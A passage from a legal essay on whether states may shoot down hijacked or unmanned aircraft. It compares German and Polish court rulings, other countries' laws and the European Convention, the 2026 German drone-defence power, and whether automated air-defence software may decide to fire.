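If nearly everyone expects the pilot to go free, the ban begins to look insincere. A government that forbids the shot while counting on someone to fire it has an undeclared policy that relies on one person's conscience, and parliament never has to vote on it. Hirsch and his fellow complainants could challenge the 2005 clause because it was in a statute, but they could not have taken a minister's private intentions to court. The pilot carries the legal risk for a decision that her superiors wanted but did not dare to put in writing. Hefendehl describes how the problem moves from the state, which may neither kill the passengers nor protect the people below, to the pilot.

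He concludes that the state should not punish her. Protecting the population is the state's most basic purpose, and he thinks a state that cannot do this has no business punishing members of the population who defend themselves. This argument would be persuasive for a private citizen who somehow brought the aircraft down. It is less persuasive for an officer who fires a state-owned missile from a state-owned fighter, possibly on a minister's order, because in that case the state has acted.

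Defenders of the ban answer that it keeps shoot-downs exceptional. The air force cannot lawfully train crews to shoot down occupied airliners or write standing orders for it, and parliament cannot gradually extend the power to lesser dangers. Because those who have to act "cannot rest upon the authorization of the law", as Lepsius put it, they have a strong personal reason to look for another way first.

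The ban also makes the shot subject to review. Prosecutors would have to investigate a homicide, and a court would examine what the pilot knew, whether she could have waited and whether a milder measure would have worked. A court could ask some of these questions under a statute that allowed the shot, but a minister who had met its conditions would have acted lawfully, and the passengers' families would have to accept that the state had done them no wrong. An excuse leaves the act unlawful, so the court would still be telling the families that the state had wronged them.

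This is a good answer as long as nobody can be sure of being excused. If acquittal is certain, the ban restrains hardly anyone and works much like a permission. Uncertainty gives the ban force, but it also means that a pilot who did what most of her fellow citizens wanted may spend years in prison. A supporter of the ruling therefore has to accept some unfairness to the pilot to protect the passengers.

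That consequence is much harder to defend when a minister has announced the order in a magazine and the air force has chosen its crews accordingly than when a pilot acts alone, as Koch does. Jung could not have claimed afterwards that he had been forced into a sudden and impossible choice, since he had made it eighteen months earlier. A government that took the ban seriously would have told its pilots that it would never order them to shoot down an occupied airliner. The German government instead told parliament that it could decide how to respond to a hijacked aircraft only case by case.

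## How Poland and other states have answered

Poland's parliament adopted a shootdown clause on 2 July 2004, six months before Germany's took effect. The Constitutional Tribunal (Trybunał Konstytucyjny) struck it down in *Wyrok z dnia 30 września 2008 r* (2008). The Polish judges knew the German ruling of 2006 and agreed that no statute may let the state kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground. They differed from the German judges on emergencies, the role of the army, and what an official might still do without a statute.

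### A clause that hardly anyone questioned

The German clause caused an argument from its first reading. According to *Zestrzelenie samolotu typu renegade a poszanowanie podstawowych praw człowieka* (Kulesza, 2008), nobody in Poland's parliament doubted that the Polish clause was constitutional, and the government's explanatory memorandum never mentioned that passengers and crew would die. A parliamentary lawyer did tell a committee that destroying an aircraft meant destroying everything in it, but the deputies paid more attention to how hard the decision would be for whoever had to make it.

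The new Article 122a of the Aviation Law let the armed forces destroy a civil aircraft if state security required it and the air defence command found that someone was using the aircraft for unlawful activities, "in particular as a means of a terrorist attack from the air". For the procedure, it referred to Article 18b of the State Border Protection Act, which gave the decision to the defence minister.

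The words "unlawful activities" got into the clause more or less by accident. The government's draft had covered only terrorist attacks. The Senate added the wider phrase to match the wording of Article 18b and considered the change purely technical. The Sejm, the lower house, accepted it with almost no discussion, although its research office had already called the drafting chaotic.

A cabinet regulation of December 2004 added a scale for foreign civil aircraft. A duty commander, at least a brigadier general, could class one as a "suspected", "probable" or "confirmed" renegade. Two of eleven warning signs were enough for suspicion. The signs included a break in radio contact and the transponder code 7600, which pilots use to report a failed radio, so an aircraft whose crew lost its radio and correctly reported the fault met the test. To class an aircraft as "confirmed", the commander needed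 information that left no doubt that someone meant to use it for a terrorist attack.

### The First President's challenge

Lech Gardocki, the First President of the Supreme Court, asked the Tribunal on 27 September 2007 to review Article 122a. Unlike the six Germans who went to court, he did not have to show that the law affected him personally.

He objected that the clause would let a minister sacrifice passengers to protect property, or because an aircraft was carrying contraband. Even if lives were at stake on the ground, he argued, the law may not rank people by their number or their chances of survival, and killing passengers to save others violates their dignity. He also thought the army should not attack a Polish airliner that had never crossed the border, because dealing with one was a job for the police.

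The government could not agree on an answer. The defence minister and the speaker of the Sejm defended the clause, while the interior minister and the prosecutor general considered it unconstitutional. The defence minister argued that an act of terror is a war crime committed in peacetime, so the state could treat civil aircraft like foreign military ones. This argument is weak because the hostages are still civilians even if the hijackers are war criminals.

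The defence minister's own figures also supported the other side's case. Polish fighters stood on 15 minutes' standby. After an interception, it would take about five more minutes to report to the minister, reach a decision and get the order to the pilots. In general, the air force could act against a renegade only after the aircraft had flown 250 to 300 km, and an airliner takes 15 to 25 minutes to fly from the border to Warsaw. Fighters based at Mińsk Mazowiecki, near the capital, would be too late to stop one coming from the north or east. From other directions, they would meet it 40 to 100 km from its target. At 800 km/h, that leaves between three and seven and a half minutes, so at the shorter distances the aircraft would hit its target before the order arrived.

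### What the Tribunal decided

Five judges heard the case on 30 September 2008 and ruled unanimously the same day. The Tribunal said that vague drafting alone would have been enough to void the clause. But parliament could then have passed a clearer version, so the judges also considered whether any such law was permissible.

The Tribunal found the rules too vague. Article 2 of the Polish constitution makes the country a democratic state governed by law, which the Tribunal interprets as requiring clear statutes. "Unlawful activities" could cover smuggling, and "state security" could mean keeping a secret. Even a terrorist attack might be aimed at an empty building. The two statutes were also inconsistent. The defence minister said that fighters would always intercept and warn an aircraft first, but Article 18b listed terrorist use among the cases in which they could skip both steps. The three-step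 scale appeared only in the regulation and had no basis in either statute.

**The right to life.** Article 38 guarantees every human being legal protection of life. The Tribunal does not regard this right as absolute, since the law allows killing in self-defence. But it accepts limits only as a last resort and only to protect something of equal rank, which excludes property and even other people's health. The judges held that the value of a life does not depend on age, health or how long it is likely to last. They rejected the claims that passengers consent by flying, that they form part of the weapon, and that the state's duty to protect people on the ground cancels its duty to protect people in the air. They added that the danger to people on the ground is nearly always hypothetical, while shooting down the aircraft means almost certain death for those on board.

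Two of the Tribunal's other arguments are weaker. It considered the clause unsuited to its purpose in many cases because the fighters would usually arrive too late. The German judges required only that a shootdown could work in some cases. That seems the better test, because under the Tribunal's test a state could fix the defect by buying faster aircraft. The Tribunal also feared that passengers would be less willing to fight the hijackers if they knew the air force might shoot them down. That knowledge is just as likely to make them more willing. The people on United 93 fought back after learning by telephone what had happened to the other aircraft.

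**Dignity.** Article 30 makes dignity inviolable. The Tribunal borrowed the German judges' idea that the state turns passengers into objects of a rescue operation for other people. To defenders of such laws, who say that only the hijackers put the passengers in this position, it added its own reply that the state had also failed to protect them from being hijacked. That is true, but the state has failed the people in the target building in the same way, so it gives no reason to prefer one group to the other.

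Gardocki relied on Article 26, which describes the tasks of the armed forces. The prosecutor general answered that the article could not be a complete list, or soldiers would be unable to help after natural disasters. The Tribunal had already found the clause void on other grounds and left the question open. Mieczychowska (2023), in *Glosa do wyroku Trybunału Konstytucyjnego z dnia 30 września 2008 r*, treats Gardocki's point as sound, but that is her view, not the Tribunal's.

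| | Germany, 2006 | Poland, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied aircraft | No statute may authorise a shootdown | The same |
| Attackers-only aircraft | Compatible with life and dignity | Would raise far less serious doubts |
| Role of the army | A separate reason for voiding the clause | Left open |
| Vague wording | Not a ground of the ruling | A separate reason for voiding the clause |
| War and emergency | Ruling limited to peacetime | No emergency law may limit dignity or the protection of life |
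| Criminal liability of those who fire | Left open | The law may excuse them but not make the killing lawful |

The most important difference between the German and Polish rulings concerns emergencies. The German judges left open a possible exception for attacks that threaten the existence of the state. The Polish Tribunal pointed to Article 233 of the Polish constitution, which forbids any statute on martial law or a state of emergency to limit dignity or the protection of life. A Polish government therefore could not revive Article 122a by declaring an emergency. The Tribunal added that a state can fight even a regular war without generally suspending basic rights. It did not explain how this applies to civilians who die when Polish forces fire at an invader.

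### What remains in Polish law

The Tribunal ended with a point that the German judges had avoided. It wrote that voiding the clause did not leave the state without legal means. Officials could still invoke necessity or, if only attackers were on board, self-defence. *Trybunał Konstytucyjny a terroryzm*, an article on the judgment, makes the same distinction between necessity and self-defence. Whoever gave the order would have to judge the situation and answer for the consequences. That person might be found to have acted without guilt, but the law could not set conditions in advance under which killing innocent people is lawful.

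This amounts to an excuse rather than a justification, and the Polish excuse is wider than the German one. Under Article 26 of the criminal code of 1997, a person who sacrifices something to avert a danger commits no crime if what they sacrifice is not clearly worth more than what they save. Unlike Germany's written excuse, it also covers people who protect strangers. But it is not available to anyone who has a special duty to protect, even at personal risk, what they sacrifice. A prosecutor could argue that a minister or an air force officer has such a duty towards the passengers, particularly since the Tribunal had just stressed that the state owes them protection.

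Kulesza thinks that parliament should not try to regulate such conflicts. In his view, the minister should follow conscience and then accept the verdict of an independent court, even after a long trial. This position is consistent, but it places a heavy burden on one person. The Tribunal's remark is also slightly awkward because it was addressed to the competent state authority, not to a private citizen in distress, and a minister could read it as advice on how to do what no statute may permit.

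Article 122a lost its force when the official gazette published the ruling in early October 2008. Gardocki had challenged only that article, so Article 18b still let the minister order the destruction of foreign civil aircraft on much the same grounds. Read literally, Polish law now protected passengers on a Polish airliner better than those on a German one. On 28 October the Tribunal formally notified the Sejm that it needed to legislate on this, according to Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Możliwość zestrzelenia samolotu pasażerskiego* (2008).

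A minister would have little chance of defending the use of such wording against an occupied foreign aircraft, because Article 38 protects every human being, not only Poles. In her 2023 review of the ruling's effects, Mieczychowska listed three means of response: necessity, self-defence and action against aircraft carrying only terrorists.

### Statute, executive authority or silence

Other states differ in where they put the power to fire, and some have not put it anywhere.

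| State | Legal text | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, until 2008 | Aviation Law, Article 122a (2004) | Defence minister |
| Russia | Counter-terrorism law, Article 7 (2006) | Left to regulations |
| Brazil | Aeronautical Code, Article 303, as amended in 1998 | President or a delegate |
| United States | Constitution, Article II (1787) | President, with power to delegate |
| France | Constitution, Article 21 (1958) | Prime minister |
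| United Kingdom | No special statute; Criminal Law Act, section 3 (1967) | Prime minister or a designated minister |

Russia's law of 6 March 2006 goes furthest. It requires the armed forces to destroy an aircraft that ignores orders to land if there is a real danger of deaths or an environmental catastrophe. They must also destroy an aircraft if they have reliable information that someone has seized it or may use it for a terrorist act, other ways of making it land have failed, and the same danger exists. These rules make no exception for passengers. They also fail the Polish requirement that the state may take life only to protect something of equal rank, because an environmental catastrophe need not kill anyone.

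Poland was not the only NATO member to choose a statute. In 2008 Kulesza counted Hungary among the states with similar rules.

Brazil shows that Gardocki's worry about smuggling was realistic. Its code lets the air force destroy an aircraft after every attempt to make it land has failed, and a 2004 decree applied this to suspected drug flights. The president delegated the decision to the commander of the air force.

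The United States has no equivalent of Article 122a. The Tribunal noted that American lawyers derive the power from the president's position as commander-in-chief, and attributed their readiness to do so partly to the American view of terrorism as war, which most of continental Europe does not share. The Tribunal also repeated the story that President Bush ordered United 93 shot down before it crashed, although the authorisation came only afterwards. Later in September 2001 the Pentagon allowed two air force generals to give such an order if there was no time to reach the president or the defense secretary.

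The French constitution makes the prime minister responsible for national defence, and according to official accounts of French air defence, the prime minister would give the order to destroy an aircraft. In Britain, the decision is generally understood to belong to the prime minister or a minister chosen in advance. The Criminal Law Act 1967 allows anyone in England to use reasonable force to prevent a crime, but Parliament did not write that rule with bystanders in mind. Neither country has a statute specifying how certain the decision-maker must be or whether the number of passengers matters.

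A state may also have neither a statute nor an announced decision-maker, but it can still shoot down an aircraft because somebody commands its fighters. West Germany had no statute on shootdowns in September 1972, when Palestinian gunmen attacked the Israeli team at the Munich Olympics. A few days later, as Kulesza recounts, the defence minister nearly ordered the air force to shoot down a Finnish aircraft that officials wrongly believed had been hijacked.

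Executive authority is quicker than a German cabinet vote and lets a government change its rules without telling potential attackers. But it leaves courts very little to examine before the power is used. Gardocki could challenge the wording of Article 122a because parliament had published it. British and American passengers have no comparable clause to challenge, and may learn the limits of the power only from an inquiry after people have died.

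Few courts have ruled on shootdown laws. The Tribunal discussed only one foreign ruling on such a law, the German one. It also cited British, Israeli and American judgments on terrorism, but these concerned matters such as detention and interrogation.

### How far the European Convention would allow such laws

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) protects life but permits force that is "absolutely necessary" for certain purposes, including the defence of "any person from unlawful violence". This exception clearly covers killing hijackers. The German lawyers whom Kulesza surveys, including Wolfgang Mitsch and Matthias Tresselt, thought that it does not cover killing passengers. The wording is a little more open than their reading, because it does not require the person killed to be the attacker.

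The European Court of Human Rights has read the exception strictly. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), it ruled against Britain after soldiers in Gibraltar killed three IRA members who turned out to be unarmed. The nearest case to a renegade aircraft is *Finogenov v. Russia* (2011). Russian forces had pumped a narcotic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen held about 900 hostages, and more than 120 of the hostages died. The court accepted the decision to use gas but condemned the badly planned rescue. It stressed that the gas was not meant to kill and left the hostages a good chance of survival. A state may therefore sometimes knowingly endanger hostages. But the comparison counts against a shootdown law, because a missile leaves passengers almost no chance of survival.

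The European Court of Human Rights has not decided whether a state may shoot down a renegade aircraft with people on board. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for the missile that killed 298 people on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, but nobody had hijacked that airliner or meant to crash it into anything.

### Two sides of a border

Because NATO leaves renegades to each state, passengers can gain or lose legal protection when their aircraft crosses a border. Between February 2006 and October 2008, one such border was the Oder, the river that forms much of the boundary between Poland and Germany and is about six minutes' flight from Berlin. Polish law allowed a minister to order the destruction of an occupied airliner, while German law did not. It is doubtful that Poland could have fired to protect Berlin, since the Polish provision, Article 122a, required a threat to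 the security of the state, which presumably meant Poland.

The Franco-German border along the Rhine is a harder case today. Suppose hijackers fly an airliner across south-western Germany towards the European Parliament in Strasbourg, about 5 km or less from the border. German fighters may follow it but may not shoot it down. The French prime minister might be willing to give the order, but French pilots would have less than half a minute to act after the airliner crossed the river, and they would be firing over the city.

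To fire earlier, France would have to shoot the aircraft down over Germany. It would need German consent, because the Chicago Convention gives each state exclusive sovereignty over its airspace. The German government is not allowed to kill the passengers and has a duty to protect them, so it can hardly authorise another state to kill them. France could claim self-defence under the UN Charter, but that claim is disputed, and the wreckage would fall on German villages.

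Helping France without consenting to the shootdown would also be awkward for Germany. French crews would depend on German radar data to be in position in time. A German officer who passes on the airliner's position gives an ally an ordinary warning, but may also be helping it to kill people whom Germany must protect. If the officer withholds the data, more people may die in Strasbourg.

A state that permits shooting down a hijacked airliner has a reason to act before the aircraft crosses into a state that may not. If the airliner is flying from France towards a German city, the French have to fire before it crosses the border or leave the decision to Germany, which may not fire at all. They would be trying to save German lives, and would have to decide knowing less about the hijackers' aim than they would a few minutes later.

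A judgment from the European Court of Human Rights could remove much of this conflict, because France, Germany and Poland are all bound by the Convention. It would not help on Poland's border with the Russian region of Kaliningrad, because Russia stopped being a party in September 2022.

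## Aircraft with nobody on board

Shooting down an empty aircraft kills no passengers, and the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2006 that neither the right to life nor human dignity prevents it. Parliament took twenty years to use this exception. Until 2012, the court's reading of the constitution ruled out military weapons in such operations, and after that no government acted quickly until drones began to appear over barracks and power stations. *Drohnenabwehr für Deutschland* (Höchst, Zirwes and colleagues, 2026), a motion by the AfD, reports that the federal criminal police had registered more than 1,000 suspicious drone flights by mid-December 2025. According to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026), the pilots are often untraceable, and experts suspect Russia of being behind many of the flights.

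In early 2026, parliament amended the Aviation Security Act to add section 15a, which allows the armed forces to use weapons against unmanned aircraft. The amendment does not define "unmanned".

### What moved from the statute to the memorandum

Under section 15a(2), the armed forces may use weapons "or other means" against unmanned aircraft to prevent an especially grave accident. The German government gives jamming as an example in the explanatory memorandum to its bill. Thiel and Probst (2025), in *Kompetenzrechtliche Fragen der Schaffung von Befugnisnormen zur Verteidigung gegen Drohnen*, also list lasers, electromagnetic pulses, GPS disruption and nets among the tools for stopping drones.

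The table compares the new power with the shootdown clause that the court voided in 2006.

| | Section 14(3), 2005 | Section 15a(2), 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft covered | Any aircraft | Unmanned aircraft |
| What someone must be planning to attack | Human lives | Human lives or a critical facility, but only the memorandum requires this |
| Only means of averting a present danger | Required by the statute | Required only by the memorandum |
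| Least harmful measure | Required | Required |
| Check the aircraft, then try to warn and divert it | Required | Not required |

The memorandum repeats the old clause almost word for word and adds critical facilities. Judges use such memoranda to interpret statutes but are not bound by them, and a soldier who reads only section 15a will not find these conditions. A legislature can easily put such conditions in the text, as the Landtag Brandenburg (2026) did in April when it passed a police law that lets officers use technical means against unmanned vehicles only if other methods would be hopeless or much harder. Leaving the conditions out of section 15a probably changes little in court, because the 2012 ruling already makes military weapons a last resort.

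Dropping the duty to check, warn and divert matters more. The memorandum justifies this on the technical ground that the duty, in section 15(1), applies only to the milder measures in section 14(1). Read literally, the rules therefore require soldiers to check a drone and try to give a warning before they fire a warning shot, but not before they shoot it down. Omitting the warning doesn't matter for a small quadcopter, but the check is also when somebody would notice a person on board.

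### The hearing and the first months

The Bundestag's interior committee questioned six experts on 26 January 2026. According to the *Wortprotokoll der 22. Sitzung* (2026), the legal scholar Simon Gauseweg welcomed the new power in principle but expected it to have hardly any practical effect, because soldiers may act only in a catastrophe. He suggested an informal test, that a threat is probably not an especially grave accident if it would not suit a prime-time thriller in which the heroine saves the day at the last second. A drone carrying explosives towards a nuclear power station passes that test, but a spy drone or a hobby drone near a runway does not. In the last two cases, the armed forces may lend the police a jammer but may not operate it themselves.

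Gauseweg concluded that the soldiers' new role either was symbolic politics or worryingly blurred police and military tasks. Arnd Krummen of the police union GdP feared such blurring. He regarded sabotage and spying by drone as police matters and thought the bill in effect lowered the threshold for using soldiers. Heiko Stotz, for the soldiers' association, supported the bill but said that neither the armed forces nor the police had enough equipment to stop drones nationwide.

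Gerald Wissel, who chairs an association of commercial drone users, said that nobody can currently tell whether a drone is a toy, is delivering medicine or is on its way to attack. He expects about 10,000 commercial drone flights a day in Germany within ten years. He also warned that shooting down a drone over an airport could close the airport as effectively as the drone itself.

The government did not answer at the hearing, where its state secretary arrived late because of a road closure and did not speak. The memorandum had already partly addressed Gauseweg's objection by stating that the accident must be on a catastrophic scale. But its examples include attacks on transport facilities that seriously disrupt supply routes, and Gauseweg had said that critical infrastructure in general was too broad a category. He has the stronger argument here, because a memorandum cannot lower a constitutional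 threshold.

The governing parties replied to the other critics a month later, in the Bundestag committee's report. The Christian Democrats said the bill clarified responsibilities. The Social Democrats pointed to a new drone unit in the federal police but thought grave dangers would still require the armed forces. The Left objected that shooting down a drone loaded with chemical, biological or radioactive material would not avert the danger. This is true of some loads and some places. The committee also asked the government to examine whether operators of critical infrastructure could be allowed to stop drones themselves. If they were, private guards would also need to know whether an aircraft was empty.

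The armed forces do not appear to have used the power yet. In August 2026 a drone carrying explosives was found at Leipzig/Halle airport (Abendzeitung, *Zentralisieren oder nicht?*, 2026) and made harmless (Rundschau Online, *Nach Drohnenvorfall*). Politicians then argued about who should prevent such attacks. An expert quoted by Volmer (*Muss die Bundeswehr die Drohnenabwehr übernehmen?*, 2026) thought the police would be unable to cope with fibre-optic drones, if not with simpler ones. Fibre-optic drones receive commands through a cable, so jamming the radio does not stop them. Twelve days after the drone made the news, Eikmanns (*Abwehr von Drohnen*, 2026) still described the division of responsibilities as chaos.

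Soldiers have other powers for many of the remaining cases. A spokesman quoted in *Bundeswehr* (2026), a report on the aviation website aero.de, said a few hundred suspected drone flights had been reported around the armed forces in recent years. The armed forces may protect their own sites under a separate law, and may shoot down a foreign state's military drone as a matter of defence. Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) argues for a similar division against spy drones, with soldiers guarding military sites and the Länder police guarding civilian ones. Gauseweg's prediction has held up so far.

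### No pilot, or no people

The EU's basic aviation regulation of 2018 defines an unmanned aircraft as one that flies, or is designed to fly, autonomously or by remote control "without a pilot on board", so an aircraft carrying passengers can still be unmanned. The EU clearly expected some to carry passengers, because its drone rules of 2019 put flights that carry people into their strictest category. American federal law excludes from its definition any aircraft in which someone on board could intervene directly. A pilotless air taxi with an emergency landing button for passengers might therefore fall outside the American definition, though it would still meet the European one.

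In 2023 the Chinese authorities certified the EHang EH216-S, a two-seat air taxi with no pilot and no controls for the passengers.

An aircraft built for a pilot can also fly with nobody on board. In July 1989 a Soviet pilot ejected from a MiG-23 over Poland because he thought the engine was failing. The jet recovered and flew about 900 km to Belgium. American F-15 crews flew alongside and saw the empty cockpit. The MiG then ran out of fuel and fell on a house near Kortrijk, killing a teenager.

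| Aircraft | Unmanned under the EU definition? | Who is on board? | Could a German statute allow a shootdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | Yes | Nobody | Yes, and section 15a does |
| Pilotless air taxi in service | Yes | Two passengers | No |
| The MiG-23 after the pilot ejected | Arguably | Nobody | Yes, but section 15a may not cover it |
| The Frankfurt motor glider of 2003 | No | Only the man threatening to crash it | Yes, but no statute does |

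The EU definition depends on the pilot, not on whether anyone uninvolved is on board, which is the test in the 2006 ruling. German lawmakers took a word that aviation law uses to describe how an aircraft is controlled and made it part of the rule for when soldiers may fire.

### An air taxi under someone else's control

Suppose an attacker takes over the control link of an air taxi with two passengers and steers it towards a full stadium. If section 15a uses the EU definition, its wording allows soldiers to shoot the taxi down, but under the 2006 ruling no statute may allow this. The attacker is not on board, and the passengers are as innocent and as trapped as those on a hijacked airliner.

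A court would almost certainly read "unmanned" in section 15a as "with nobody on board". German judges prefer an interpretation that keeps a statute constitutional if the wording allows one, and the wording here does. But a court would probably rule only after a shot had been fired. Parliament could settle the word's meaning beforehand by adding a one-line definition.

Jamming may not be a safe alternative. If the taxi's designers have programmed it to land when it loses its link, jamming may only force it to land, which section 14(1) permits even with people on board once warnings have failed. If the taxi would fall instead, jamming could kill the passengers, just as a missile would. And if the attacker has loaded a new route into the taxi's computer, jamming the link may have no effect.

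### A light aircraft on the radar

A slow, low radar echo without a transponder signal may be a drone, but it may also be a microlight or a glider, because small aircraft can legally fly without transponders in much of German airspace. Eyewitnesses also mistake crewed aircraft for drones. When Americans reported thousands of drones over New Jersey in late 2024, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found that many were crewed aircraft flying lawfully.

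Piloted and unpiloted aircraft are sometimes the same model. In April 2024 Ukraine attacked a site in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 km away, apparently with converted A-22s, two-seat aircraft popular with hobby pilots. Radar cannot show whether an A-22 has a pilot or explosives in the cabin, and a camera can only do so if it is close enough to see through the glass.

A warning would help show whether anybody is on board. A hobby pilot who sees a helicopter or a flare will probably turn away, while a drone on a programmed route will carry on. A reaction is therefore good evidence that somebody is on board, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that nobody is, because a pilot may be unconscious, confused or looking the other way.

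Section 15a does not allow a soldier to shoot down a hobby pilot, but a soldier who does so by mistake might still have acted lawfully, because German police law generally judges officers by what a careful person could have known at the time. That depends on what counts as careful, and section 15a no longer requires the precaution that would have done most to prevent the mistake.

### An airliner beside the drone

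A missile fired at the drone could miss and hit a nearby airliner, or explode close enough to damage it, as Russian missiles aimed at drones did near Grozny in 2024. The 2006 ruling concerned the deliberate killing of people on board the aircraft under attack. It did not settle how much risk the state may impose on people in another aircraft, so the acceptable risk depends mainly on whether the shot is proportionate.

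The answer should depend on the drone's target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone has a 5% chance of hitting the airliner if nobody stops it, and the shot has a 1% chance of bringing the airliner down. Firing then makes the passengers safer, so nobody is trading their lives for other people's. If the drone is heading for a power station and doesn't endanger the airliner, the same shot adds a 1% risk to the passengers for other people's benefit. Societies accept small risks like this from police cars and ambulances. But if the shot were almost certain to destroy the airliner, the state would again be deciding that passengers must die to save others, even though their plane had not been hijacked.

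The gentler methods also carry risks here. GPS disruption can affect the airliner's navigation as well as the drone's. Krummen told the committee that he did not know how equipment that only detects drones would affect the aircraft it was meant to protect.

### Wreckage over a city

A drone carrying explosives may still explode after soldiers hit it, and whatever they fire at it also falls to the ground. When Polish forces fought off drones in September 2025, a house in the village of Wyryki lost its roof. A Polish minister later said everything indicated that a missile from a Polish jet had hit it.

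Suppose the explosion kills everyone within 20 metres, an area of about 1,250 square metres. In a city with 4,000 residents per square kilometre, an area that size contains five people on average, though walls would protect many of them. In a crowd with two people per square metre, it contains 2,500. Someone who decides by counting lives will therefore shoot the aircraft down. But the five people, unlike the passengers of a renegade airliner, were probably in no danger before the shot, so in one respect it is harder to justify than the one the court prohibited.

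In 2005 the parties described to the court a policy of not firing when wreckage was certain to injure people below. If soldiers applied it to drones, they would often have to hold fire over a city, even with a crowd in danger. But they have more time than crews facing an airliner to choose where to shoot. An attack drone flying at 180 km/h needs ten minutes to cover 30 km, while an airliner needs a little over two. Soldiers who detect the drone early can shoot it down over fields.

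### Proving that nobody is there

An aircraft's size is the best evidence that nobody is on board. A 20 kg drone cannot carry a person, and a camera or a good radar can usually show roughly how big an aircraft is. If it is too small to carry anyone, soldiers don't need to check a register or passenger list. The difficult cases are aircraft large enough to hold a person.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
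|---|---|---|
| Radio identification from the drone | The operator and perhaps the model | Attackers can switch it off or fake it |
| Aircraft register | Whether the model can carry people | It does not cover a particular flight |
| The operator's booking and seat data | Whether passengers boarded | It takes time, and an attacker may have altered it |
| Camera or heat sensor alongside | Whether somebody is visible | Darkness, reflections, or a person lying down |

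Wissel considers today's radio identification entirely inadequate. He wants every user of the lower airspace, including gliders and balloons, to carry a light transponder called ADS-L, which he says costs a few hundred euros. Soldiers would then be much less likely to mistake a hobby pilot for a drone. But even if everybody complied, a radar echo without a transponder signal could still come from a glider with a flat battery, so ground radar and visual checks at close range would remain necessary. Wissel suggested sending up police drones to identify suspicious drones.

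If the purpose of a drone too small to hold a person is in doubt, the doubt should count against the owner, because shooting it down by mistake destroys only property. The state should treat anything larger as occupied until somebody has positive evidence that it is empty. The 2006 ruling's "no indications" test is too weak for this, because there will be no indications of people on board if nobody checks for them.

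The stricter rule could lead to deaths. If a converted two-seater appears at night 10 km from a crowded stadium, soldiers have little more than three minutes, and a camera may not reach it in time. They would then have to let it continue, though it might turn out to be empty. An attacker who knew the rule could choose an aircraft with a cabin for this reason.

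## Whether a machine may take the decision

No court has ruled on whether software may fire at a civil aircraft without a person approving the shot, so lawyers have to infer an answer from rulings about people. The closest case involving machines concerns the SM-70, a device that East Germany fitted to parts of its western border fence and that fired steel fragments when somebody disturbed a wire. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights condemned these devices and the border mines for their "automatic and indiscriminate effect". But the people they killed were only trying to leave the country, and the court also condemned the shooting of such people by border guards. It did not have to decide whether an automatic weapon is acceptable when it stops a real attack.

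### Advice, veto and machine decision

Software can take part in a shootdown in three ways.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What happens if no human acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Classifies the aircraft and recommends a response | The aircraft flies on |
| Veto | Selects the aircraft and starts a countdown that a human can stop | The missile launches |
| Machine decision | Selects the aircraft and fires without asking anyone | The missile launches |

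When software only advises, a named person still gives the order and a court can ask that person for reasons. But a minister who hears that the software rates an airliner as 97% likely to be hostile has little evidence to weigh against that figure. If approving takes two seconds and refusing means having to argue the case, people will mostly approve. Someone who has three minutes to veto a machine's decision, and a fighter pilot's report to read, might exercise more judgement than a minister who approves the software's advice in seconds.

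Legally, though, a system that fires unless an officer vetoes it is much closer to a machine decision, because nobody has ordered the shot. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court considered the cabinet's practice of circulating draft regulations and treating ministers who did not object by a deadline as having agreed. It held that this was not enough for a decision of the whole government. An officer's silence during a 30-second countdown can hardly count as an order to kill if ministers' silence is not enough to enact an ordinary regulation.

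### A firing rule is a general authorisation

Before a battery can fire by itself, someone has to write a rule for when it should. The rule might be to engage any aircraft that flies towards the government district below 1,000 metres and ignores two radio calls. Like the shootdown clause of 2005, such a rule sets conditions, allows the destruction of whatever meets them, and applies to every future case. The Federal Constitutional Court does not let parliament authorise such a rule for occupied aircraft. The air force cannot authorise one through a software setting either, because the state needs a statute to take a life.

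The software version goes further than the 2005 clause, which allowed the minister to fire but did not require it. A battery in automatic mode fires whenever the conditions are met, even where any minister would have hesitated.

A defender of a firing rule can answer that writing the rule is not the same as ordering someone's death. The rule's author cannot know whether an occupied aircraft will ever meet the conditions, and states run many systems, such as motorways, that will foreseeably kill somebody. This is a good answer for some rules. If a battery may fire only at objects too small to hold a person, and a fault makes it hit a light aircraft, the death is an accident that the state was trying to prevent.

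But a rule to shoot down any aircraft that ignores two calls covers occupied airliners, as the 2005 clause did, and the drafters of that clause could not know who would be on board either. So the test should be whether destroying an occupied aircraft would be a malfunction or a result of following the rule as written.

### What Germany decided about self-driving cars

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry and chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, published twenty rules for automated driving, including rules for cars that may have to choose whom to hit. The commission prohibited offsetting victims against one another and any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. But it thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It added that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice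 people who have no part in creating them.

These positions are consistent if one considers when the choice is made. The commission reasoned that programming to minimise victims need not violate dignity if it lowers every road user's risk to the same degree. This is the argument from advance agreement again, and it is stronger for cars than for aircraft, because drivers are also pedestrians at other times and the carmaker does not want the car to hit anyone. A shootdown rule benefits people on the ground and puts much of the risk on frequent flyers. The missile is also built to destroy what it hits, while a braking car only limits the damage from a collision that nobody planned.

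The commission's closest question to that of a renegade aircraft was what to do when several lives are already in immediate danger. It found it reasonable to ask for the course of action that would cause the fewest deaths, but its members did not reach full consensus, despite having months to consider the question, and recommended further study.

Parliament was more cautious still. Since July 2021 the Road Traffic Act has required driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that ranks human life above everything else. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The Act has no rule on whether the system may consider how many people are at risk. It also requires a human technical supervisor who can switch the car off remotely, though no supervisor could react in the last second before a crash.

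The law on self-driving cars offers little support for programming an air-defence battery to shoot down an airliner with 200 people aboard to save 3,000 in a tower. The commission rejected outright the active sacrifice of uninvolved people, and parliament refused to include the number of people in the rule, even for accidents.

### Whether being killed by a machine is a further wrong

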